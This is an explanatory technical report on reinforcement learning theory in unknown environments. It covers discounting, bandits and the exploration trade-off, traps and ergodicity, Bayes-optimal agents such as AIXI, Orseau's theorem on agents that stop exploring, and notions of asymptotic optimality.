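# Reinforcement learning in unknown environments: exploration, discounting and the agent's own future

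## Learning to act in a world not known in advance

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The agent begins without a description of its surroundings. It takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and has to work out from the record of these which ways of acting bring more reward. Its best-known successes include programs that learned to play backgammon and Atari video games.

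A learner that plays a video game badly loses and starts again. In other environments a mistake may be permanent, and a learner that does not yet know its environment cannot be sure beforehand which mistakes are. Theorists do not agree on what to require of a learner in that position.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its cameras and other sensors supply the observations, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a set goal.

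The *history* is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history, and the theory treats an agent as identical to its policy. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The model keeps agent and environment strictly separate, which fits a chess program well but a robot less well, since the robot's hardware is part of the world it acts on.

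The agent's aim is to collect reward, but a sum of rewards without end may be infinite, and then it cannot rank policies. A *discount function* removes the problem by giving each time step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$, with weights that add up to a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$ of everything before step $t$, is then the expected discounted future reward divided by the remaining weight:

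$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1, the division keeps every value between 0 and 1 as well. A reward of 1 at every step from now on has value 1, whether "now" is the first step or the millionth. Aslanides leaves the division out in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates agents of this kind. This changes the scale of the values but not the ranking of policies after a given history. If there are also finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, every environment has at least one policy with the highest value.

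The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The remaining weight is $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so after $k$ more steps a fraction $\gamma^k$ of it is left. The *effective horizon* $H_t(\varepsilon)$ measures how far ahead an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$, so the next $k$ steps hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting it is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 44 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. A planner that ignores everything beyond the effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most $\varepsilon$. The geometric horizon stays the same length as the agent ages, which is not true of every discount function.

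### Why an agent must sometimes try the worse-looking option

The simplest problem in the field is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each action pulls one of several levers, each lever gives a reward drawn from its own fixed distribution, and the environment never changes.

An agent can pull either of two levers. It knows that lever A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns the good case a probability of 0.3. *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, here lever A, since B's expected reward is only 0.3 per pull. *Exploration* means trying B to find out which case holds. With $m$ pulls left, staying with A yields $0.5m$. Trying B once and then keeping the better lever yields $m$ with probability 0.3 and $0.5(m-1)$ with probability 0.7, for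 an average of $0.65m - 0.35$, which is larger than $0.5m$ when at least three pulls remain. Under geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, the normalized values are 0.5 for staying with A and $0.3 + 0.35\gamma$ for trying B, so trying B is better when $\gamma$ exceeds 4/7. Whether to explore therefore depends on what the agent believes about B and how far ahead it looks.

Most bandits are noisier than this one. A single pull reveals little, so the agent has to keep weighing the lever with the best record against the lever it knows least about. Leike notes that the agent will still behave well in the long run if it pulls a random lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ and the best-looking lever otherwise. It is harder to keep losses small along the way. The agent can recover from mistakes in a bandit because a bad pull loses at most the reward of one step and leaves both levers available.

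### From bandits to arbitrary environments

A *Markov decision process* adds a state. The next observation and reward depend on the last observation and the action, but on nothing earlier, so the last observation contains all the information the agent needs to choose well. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state. Most Atari games are Markov decision processes if we treat the last four screen frames as one observation. With more than one state, an action both brings a reward and determines the agent's next state, from which some other states may be unreachable.

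In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent receives only incomplete or noisy information about the underlying state. For example, a shopper cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. Policies therefore need memory, whereas in a fully observed process the current state is enough.

A *general environment* drops the remaining restrictions and can be any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history. Hutter uses this setting in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* and points out that it includes even games against an opponent. Each history can still be treated as a state, but then no state ever occurs twice, because a history only grows. Going back to where one was before a mistake, a natural idea in a board game, therefore no longer has an obvious meaning.

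### What the agent believes

Since the agent does not know the true environment, it works with a list of candidates. Its *prior* is the weight $w(\nu)$ that it gives to each candidate $\nu$ before any evidence; the weights are positive and add up to 1. Its *mixture*, usually written $\xi$, is the weighted average of what the candidates predict. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the weights in the light of the evidence:

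$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that candidate $\nu$ assigns to the observations and rewards in $h$, given the agent's actions. An observation that was improbable under a candidate lowers that candidate's weight, and an impossible one reduces it to zero. An agent is *Bayes-optimal* if it maximises expected discounted reward under the mixture. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, whose candidates are all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

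All this assumes that the true environment is on the list. Leike considers this a weak assumption when the list includes all computable environments. It is much stronger for the short lists that a practical system could handle.

*Information gain* measures how far new evidence moves the posterior. It is the relative entropy $\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\log_2\big(w'(\nu)/w(\nu)\big)$, in bits, where $w$ are the old weights and $w'$ the new ones. In the bandit with two levers, pulling A gains nothing, because the agent already knows what A pays. Pulling B gains $\log_2(1/0.3) \approx 1.74$ bits if it pays and $\log_2(1/0.7) \approx 0.51$ bits if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.88 bits. An agent could choose its experiments by expected information gain alone, ignoring reward.

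### Regret, and the worlds where it can stay low

*Regret* scores a learner against a rival that knew the environment from the start. After $m$ steps in the true environment $\mu$ it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The definition uses no discounting, so a reward lost early counts as much as one lost late. A learner can't avoid some regret while it learns, so the usual requirement is that regret be *sublinear*, meaning that the average loss per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero. Learners can achieve this in bandit problems. With $k$ levers, no learner can push its worst-case regret below the order of $\sqrt{km}$, but $\sqrt{km}$ becomes a smaller share of $m$ as $m$ grows.

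Elsewhere, the main obstacle is the *trap*, a situation that the agent enters through its own action and from which it can never regain good reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in 100 ends with someone wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total by its 112th trip and continues to earn.

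Either of two properties rules out traps in a Markov decision process. A process is *ergodic* if every policy returns to every state in finite expected time. It is *communicating* if from every state some policy reaches every other state in finite expected time. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, trace the large difference between these properties to the words "every" and "some". If an agent can always walk through a door between two rooms, the process is communicating. It is not ergodic, because a policy of staying put never reaches the other room. In an ergodic process the agent returns to every state whatever policy it follows, whereas in a communicating process it can always return but has to find a policy that does so.

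Some papers use both words in other senses. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses "ergodicity" to mean that, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other, which is the communicating property. It adds that most physical systems lack this property because they would break before the learner had explored much. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires that no policy lock the process into a fixed cycle. Baumann and colleagues mainly study the ergodicity of a stream of rewards, which holds when the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. A world that always gives the same reward meets this condition, whatever its states are like.

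"Weakly communicating" is also used inconsistently. In its standard sense, as in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it describes a set of states that can all reach one another, plus some further states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. Leike uses it for what this report calls "communicating", and Arora and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. Below, "ergodic" always describes what holds under every policy, and "communicating" what holds under some policy.

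### Two doors

A simple example shows how traps affect regret. Leike takes it from Hutter's earlier work, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has a version called "Heaven or Hell". At the first step, the agent must choose one of two doors, and it can never go back. In the A-world, door A leads to reward 1 at every step forever, and door B leads to reward 0 forever. In the B-world, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot observe anything beforehand that tells it which world it is in.

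An agent that always takes door A has regret 0 in the A-world and regret $m$ after $m$ steps in the B-world. These regrets are reversed for an agent that always takes door B. If the agent takes door A with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)m$ in the A-world and $pm$ in the B-world. These add up to $m$, so the larger is at least $m/2$. A fair coin gives $m/2$ in both worlds, so randomising can at best halve the worst-case regret. This calculation covers every possible policy, because nothing the agent does after the first step affects its reward.

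So no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in a class of environments that contains both worlds. The class of all computable environments contains both, since a few lines of code can simulate each one.

The agent learns which world it is in only after it can no longer switch doors. One step behind a door, it can infer the world with certainty from the reward. Starting from an even prior, it gains one full bit, which is all there was to learn. If the doors were the levers of a bandit, the agent would get the same evidence by trying A and seeing a 0, but it could then switch to B, for a total regret of 1.

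A prior does not remove the difficulty either, because it may favor the wrong world. An agent that gives the B-world a weight of 0.9 will take door B, and its expected regret under its own beliefs is only $0.1m$. In the A-world its regret is still $m$. Real doors come with hints, such as a sign or a smell of smoke, but a hint helps only an agent whose prior already connects it with the right outcome, and a class that includes every computable environment also includes worlds where the hint misleads. The result concerns guarantees across all the worlds in a class, so a learner with well-founded beliefs can still do very well in the world it actually meets.

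*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes that the best attainable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Otherwise a learner may unknowingly enter a region where that average is lower, and from then on lose a fixed amount of reward per step. Communicating processes meet this condition whatever their rewards, because of how their states are connected. A process with regions cut off from one another can also meet it if the best attainable average is the same in each region. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes weak communication as necessary for low regret, which is best read as a claim about guarantees that must hold for any rewards.

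The demand on the learner has to be relaxed, and there are four main ways to do this. The first drops the guarantee for each separate world and requires only that the agent maximise expected reward under its prior, so it explores only when it expects to gain by it. The second, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's value to approach, in every world of the class, the best value attainable from its current position, so an agent can meet the standard even after an irreversible mistake. The third, used in much of the theory of regret, requires low regret only in worlds where mistakes are *recoverable*, meaning that the loss from past mistakes shrinks to zero over time if the agent acts optimally from now on. The fourth allows for mistakes that are final and has the learner hold back from untried actions or, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell,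 2024) proposes, turn to a *mentor*, a trusted agent or person who can choose in its place.

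## The view that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain

On the Bayesian view, an agent needs no separate rule for exploration. It maximises expected discounted reward under its mixture, planning later actions that can depend on what it learns from earlier ones. The value it assigns to an action therefore includes the value of what it expects to learn. The agent tries an untested action if and only if the expected gain from better later choices outweighs the reward it gives up now.

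The best value attainable under the mixture $\xi$ satisfies a recursive equation that shows where information enters. Write $e_t$ for the observation and reward at step $t$ together. Then

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\Gamma_t}$$

The term $\gamma_t r_t$ is the immediate reward, and the next term is the value of continuing with beliefs updated on $e_t$. An informative action raises this second term. In the earlier bandit, lever A gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B either always gives 1 (with probability 0.3) or always gives 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying B is worth 0.615, against 0.5 for staying with A. If the agent were told which kind of lever B was before choosing, its value would be $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Trying B therefore captures most of the value of knowing, and the remaining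 0.035 is the expected loss from having to try B to find out.

An agent following the Bayes-optimal policy explores only when it expects to gain by its own beliefs. Leike often treats this policy as an optimal way of exploiting, but notes that this is not strictly true, because the policy does explore. The agent also has no need to revise its plan after an observation if its discounting is time-consistent, meaning that the passing of time alone never makes it prefer a different plan. Maximising under the posterior then continues the plan it made under the prior.

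### The Gittins index

Such a plan is usually far too large to compute. With ten levers, the agent would have to consider every combination of beliefs it might come to hold about them. In 1979 Gittins found a way to avoid this for bandits, a result Leike calls a breakthrough. The agent computes one number for each lever, without looking at the other levers, and pulls the lever with the highest number.

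This number, the *Gittins index*, is a fair price for access to the lever. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed payment at every step forever, or pull the lever at least once and switch to the payment whenever it likes. The index is the payment that makes the two options equally good. As a formula, it is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that any stopping rule $\tau$ can achieve:

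$$G=\sup_{\tau\geq 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k r_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k\right]}$$

The method needs geometric discounting, separate beliefs about each lever, and levers that stay as they are while nobody pulls them.

For lever B, the best stopping rule is to stop after a 0 and to continue forever after a 1, which gives $G = 0.3/(1-0.7\gamma)$. The index is 0.3 for an agent that cares only about the next step, 0.81 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.98 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The lever's expected reward per pull is always 0.3. The difference between the index and this expected reward is the value of the information, which grows with the agent's patience.

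With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent won't explore if lever A pays more than lever B's index of 0.81. If A paid 0.85 instead of 0.5, for example, the agent would never pull B, even though B has a 0.3 probability of being the better lever.

### How an optimal player can settle on the worse lever

Noise makes this possible even after the agent has tried both levers. Suppose that A always pays 0.5, while B pays 1 with a fixed probability on each pull and otherwise 0. The agent considers it equally likely that this probability is 0.8 or 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy is to pull B until its failures outnumber its successes by two, then switch to A. By then, the agent's probability that B is the 0.8 lever has fallen to 1/17, which is below the threshold of about 0.16 needed to make another pull worthwhile.

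The switch is permanent because pulling lever A gives the agent no new evidence about either lever. If B is the good kind, the agent has a $(0.2/0.8)^2 = 1/16$ chance of an unlucky run that makes it abandon a lever worth 0.8 per pull for one worth 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent waits for a deficit of three before switching, which reduces the probability to 1/64.

None of these players has made an error, given its beliefs. At the start, the rule has an expected value of about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for never trying B, and no other rule has a higher expected value under the same beliefs. A rule that never gave up on B would lose more when B is bad than it would gain when B is good.

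Leike describes a class of bandits in which the agent knows that a better lever exists but does not look for it. Of the $n+1$ levers, the first pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the good lever is equally likely to be any of ten, the first lever pays 0.95, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then staying with the first lever is worth 0.95. Guessing once and returning to the first lever if the guess fails is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.87$, and searching until the good lever turns up is worth about 0.65. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never searches. Without discounting, its regret over ten steps is 0.5, compared with roughly 5 for a search. But its regret grows by 0.05 per step, and after about a hundred steps it exceeds the regret of searching.

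### AIXI

AIXI applies the same principle to general environments. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it by a formula in which maximisation and expectation alternate. With the posterior weights written out, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\lim_{m\to\infty}\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\right)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$$

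Each maximum represents a choice by the agent, and each sum averages over the environment's possible responses. The product is the probability that candidate $\nu$ assigns to one particular course of events. A candidate's prior weight is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. A candidate whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

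Information has value because the maximum over $a_{t+1}$ comes after the sum over $e_t$, which lets the agent choose a different second action for each result of the first. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would have to commit to a fixed sequence of actions. In the bandit with levers A and B, it would pull A forever, for a value of 0.5, because it could not act on the result of trying B.

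*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives AIXI from the optimal agent for a known environment by replacing that environment with the mixture. It acknowledges that the error bounds for pure prediction have no counterpart for an agent that acts, so we have to expect less of such an agent.

AIXI is a theoretical standard, since no program can compute it, and even small approximations are difficult. Aslanides and colleagues note that a six-by-six grid with only two kinds of tile gives $2^{36}$ candidate worlds, about 70 billion. Their experiments used two models that avoid listing every world. In one, the agent was uncertain only about where the rewards were, and in the other it held separate beliefs about each tile, so the layout could be unknown too. The researchers estimated values by sampling possible futures up to a finite horizon.

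*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIXI, a Bayesian agent, solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". At first AIXI is very uncertain about its environment, and actions that reduce this uncertainty count as high-reward actions because they help it get more reward later. AIXI has no reason to seek information that makes no difference to its rewards, whereas an agent with a bonus for novelty may keep looking at things only because they are new. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it "naturally stops exploring".

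They also qualify the claim that AIXI is optimal. No agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. The phrase about certainty needs a qualification too. An agent stops exploring when it judges that learning more would lose it more reward than it would gain, and it can reach that judgement while still very ignorant. In Leike's bandits, for example, the agent never starts exploring, although it has no idea which of the ten levers is the good one.

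### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through an example that has the main features of AIXI's situation but is simple enough to calculate by hand. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. The agent does not know $i$, and action 1 may never give a reward. The agent assigns this last case a prior weight of 1/2 and each $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$. The discount factor is 0.9.

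At step 0, the probability that action 1 already pays is 1/4. If the agent tries it once and goes back to action 0 after a failure, the expected value is

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

Never trying is worth 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point.

Now suppose that the agent has tried action 1 at step 100 and received nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100. The case in which action 1 never pays now has a posterior weight of 102/103, and all the remaining cases share 1/103. In the first case, another trial costs one step's reward, so the agent gets at most $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. In the others it can get at most 1. Another trial is therefore worth at most

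$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

Continuing with action 0 is worth at least 0.5, so the agent does not try again.

Cohen and colleagues compare particular policies and do not work out the Bayes-optimal one, but the bound covers any plan that begins with another trial, whatever the agent would do afterwards. The agent learns nothing about action 1 while it takes action 0, so the bound also holds at every later step and the agent never tries action 1 again. After a failed trial at step $s$, the weight of the hopeless case is $(s+2)/(s+3)$, and the same calculation rules out any further trial once $s$ is at least 9, well before step 100. The agent can therefore make at most ten failed trials in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is $s = 99$.

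If action 1 begins to give a reward of 1 at step 200, an agent that stopped exploring at step 100 will receive 1/2 per step forever instead of 1. The agent had assigned this kind of outcome a nonzero probability of less than 1%.

### Orseau's theorem

AIXI does not escape this problem, despite its much richer set of candidates. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) recounts Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's value would approach the best attainable value in every computable environment, at least on average over time. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can fall short, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any prior that stays fixed.

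In Leike's version, the theorem applies to every class that contains all computable environments. For any Bayes-optimal agent, the class includes an environment in which, at every step from some $t_0$ onwards, the agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best attainable value.

The proof starts with an environment $\mu$ in which the agent gives up a larger share of its discounted future reward the later it explores. The agent begins in a home state, where action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves it at home. Action $\alpha$ sends it on a detour through $n$ states that give no reward, and then back home. If the agent sets out at step $t$, $n$ is the effective horizon $H_t(1/t)$, so the detour takes up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour that begins at step 10 lasts 22 steps, and one that begins at step 1,000 lasts 66.

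Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent takes $\alpha$ infinitely often in this environment. Whenever it starts a detour at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which tends to zero. If the true environment is among a Bayesian agent's candidates, the agent eventually learns the value of the policy it follows, in the sense that the difference between $V^\pi_\xi$ and $V^\pi_\mu$ goes to zero with probability 1. So when the agent starts a late detour, it must itself expect almost no reward.

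But the agent can always choose to take $\beta$ forever, which earns 1/2 in $\mu$ and at least 0 in every other candidate environment. Because $\mu$ is deterministic and consistent with every observation, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore estimates that this policy is worth at least $w(\mu)/2$. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01, for example, this lower bound is 0.005, and the expected value of taking $\alpha$ eventually falls below it. A Bayes-optimal agent does not choose an action it expects to be worse, so it takes $\alpha$ only finitely many times.

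The second half of the proof changes the environment after the agent has stopped exploring. Let $t_0$ be a step after the agent has returned from its last detour. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, and from then on gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes $\alpha$. This environment is computable, since its program needs only a program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$. An agent that never takes $\alpha$ after $t_0$ sees the same things in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it keeps taking $\beta$. It receives 1/2 at every step, although it could receive 1 by taking $\alpha$.

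The agent's estimate of its own policy is correct throughout, because it expects 1/2 and gets 1/2. Its mistake is about an action it no longer takes, so it receives no evidence about that action. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The theorem applies to every prior with positive weights, so AIXI can fail without a bad prior, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes its failure to the possibility of choosing one. Some priors do make matters much worse. The prior determines when the agent stops, so a different prior would move the failure to a different environment.

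### Whether stopping is a fault

Depending on its prior and what it has seen, AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a world where a trial can destroy the agent, so they do not regard the theorem as an objection to AIXI. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

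A Bayesian agent weighs a fatal risk like any other possible loss. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and can try an untested action with a 2% chance of yielding a reward of 1 per step forever. If a failed trial loses only one step's reward, the trial is worth about 0.505, compared with 0.5 for not trying, so the agent tries it. If there is also a 2% chance that the trial ends all reward for good, its value falls to about 0.495 and the agent declines. The break-even point is a fatal risk of about 1%. The agent needs no separate safety rule to decide this, but its prior must give the danger roughly the right weight.

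This defence covers only part of what Orseau proved. In his environment $\mu$ no trial is fatal, since every detour leads back home, and in the example with discount 0.9 the agent loses only half a point of reward on a failed trial. Those agents stop exploring because they discount the future, so a small chance of a permanent gain doesn't make up for a small immediate loss. The better defence in such cases is that the expected loss from stopping is small. After the failure at step 100, the agent assigns probability 1/103 to action 1 ever yielding a reward. If action 1 would do so, the agent loses at most 1/2 by not trying it, so its expected shortfall against a fully informed agent is below 0.005.

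That defence depends entirely on the agent's own probabilities. In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the conclusion was not simply to prefer Bayes-optimal agents to asymptotically optimal ones. The reply was that one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because "it all depends on its prior". Almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that includes all computable environments. Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore tells us almost nothing about its behaviour unless we also know its prior, and people who don't share that prior have no particular reason to be content with when the agent stops exploring.

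### When the evidence is sufficient

Hutter's *self-optimising theorem* gives conditions under which a Bayes-optimal agent does approach the best attainable value. Let $\pi$ be the policy that produces the history in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose that there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ such that, for every candidate $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. Then the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ also approaches the best value in the true environment, $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$, on those same histories.

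In words, if at each late step some single policy $\pi_t$ would be nearly optimal in every candidate, then the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment $\mu$. The proof starts from the fact that, under the posterior, the Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high an average value as $\pi_t$. Its average shortfall over the candidates is therefore no larger than that of $\pi_t$, which goes to zero. The shortfall in $\mu$ is one of the terms in this average, and its weight $w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ stays away from zero because $\mu$ is the truth, so the shortfall in $\mu$ must also go to zero.

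Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's original statement is not explicit about which histories it covers. It covers the histories that $\pi$ generates, and $\pi$ need not be the Bayesian agent. If $\pi$ explores thoroughly, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent given $\pi$'s history would act almost optimally from then on, but not that the Bayesian agent would have generated such a history itself. We also can't simply let the agent explore until it knows enough and then switch to the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent should switch when that policy's value is close to the best value in $\mu$, but it can't check this without knowing $\mu$.

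For the Bayesian agent's own histories, the condition must hold whatever the agent has done so far. Hutter showed that it does in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit as it ages. In such a process, an agent can explore everything to any given accuracy in a fixed number of steps. The policy $\pi_t$ can therefore explore again from scratch, regardless of the past, and this exploration takes up a vanishing share of the horizon as the horizon grows. Bandits belong to this class, so the player abandoned the better lever with probability 1/16 because its horizon was fixed, and it would return to lever B if its horizon grew.

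The same condition explains the case of the agent that stopped at step 100. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, a trial loses 0.05 of value if action 1 never gives reward, and refusing to try loses up to 0.5 if action 1 has since begun to give reward. No single policy is nearly optimal in both cases, so the theorem does not apply. With a growing horizon, one step's reward becomes a negligible part of the total, so trying action 1 once more is nearly optimal in both cases. The agent would then go on testing it from time to time. A growing horizon does not help in Orseau's environment $\mu$, because each detour there lasts for a whole effective horizon and so loses nearly all the value the agent counts, however long that horizon becomes.

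## The view that an agent must eventually act optimally

Depending on its prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may stick to an inferior action forever. Asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on the prior. It requires the agent to do well in the long run in each environment of a class, so a failure in one environment counts even if the agent gave that environment a tiny weight. The agent may still use a prior to choose its actions. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, present this standard as a way to fix the Bayesian approach. In their view, a Bayesian agent "does not explore enough to lose the prior's bias", while an agent with the same beliefs that explores more can be optimal in an objective sense. The standard still depends on the class of environments and on the discount function, so it is only partly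 objective.

### Three kinds of convergence

Let $\Delta_t$ be the agent's shortfall at step $t$ in the true environment $\mu$:

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

Both values start from the history that the agent itself has produced. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the shortfall $\Delta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is asymptotically optimal *in mean* if the expected shortfall $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]$ goes to zero. Since shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, this happens exactly when the probability of a shortfall above any fixed positive size goes to zero.

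The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one lever always pays 1, the other pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These mistakes become rare enough that the average shortfall goes to zero, so the agent passes the weak test in this bandit. It fails the in-mean test because it is certain to lose at least $1-\gamma$ of value at every power of two.

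For the opposite case, divide time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and suppose an agent does badly throughout the $n$-th block with probability $1/n$, independently of the other blocks. The probability of a large shortfall at any given late step goes to zero, so the agent passes the in-mean test. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. At the end of each bad block, at least half of all steps so far have been bad, so the average shortfall does not converge to zero.

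### Exploring for a whole horizon, again and again

Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* uses environments in which a better option becomes available at a step the agent does not know. In the plain environment $\mu$, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. For every step $T$ there is also an environment $\nu_T$ that behaves like $\mu$ until $T$. After that, "down" begins to pay 1 once the agent has taken it for enough consecutive steps to cover a quarter of its remaining discount weight, which takes 3 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 29 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

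Shorter trials of "down" give no reward in either kind of environment, so the agent cannot learn from them which one it is in. A full trial rules out only those $\nu_T$ whose path would already have been open when the trial began. A candidate with a later $T$ always remains, so the agent must repeat the trial forever. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues state the general rule that the agent has to explore "infinitely often for the duration of an effective horizon".

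Exploring one random step at a time is not enough. Leike's rule for bandits, which takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, produces infinitely many single random actions. But the probability of three random actions in a row is about $1/t^3$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent takes three random actions in a row only finitely many times.

### What a deterministic agent cannot achieve

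*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* contains three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The paper defines a policy as a function from histories to actions, so its theorems cover only deterministic policies, although its summary includes the broader claim that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal.

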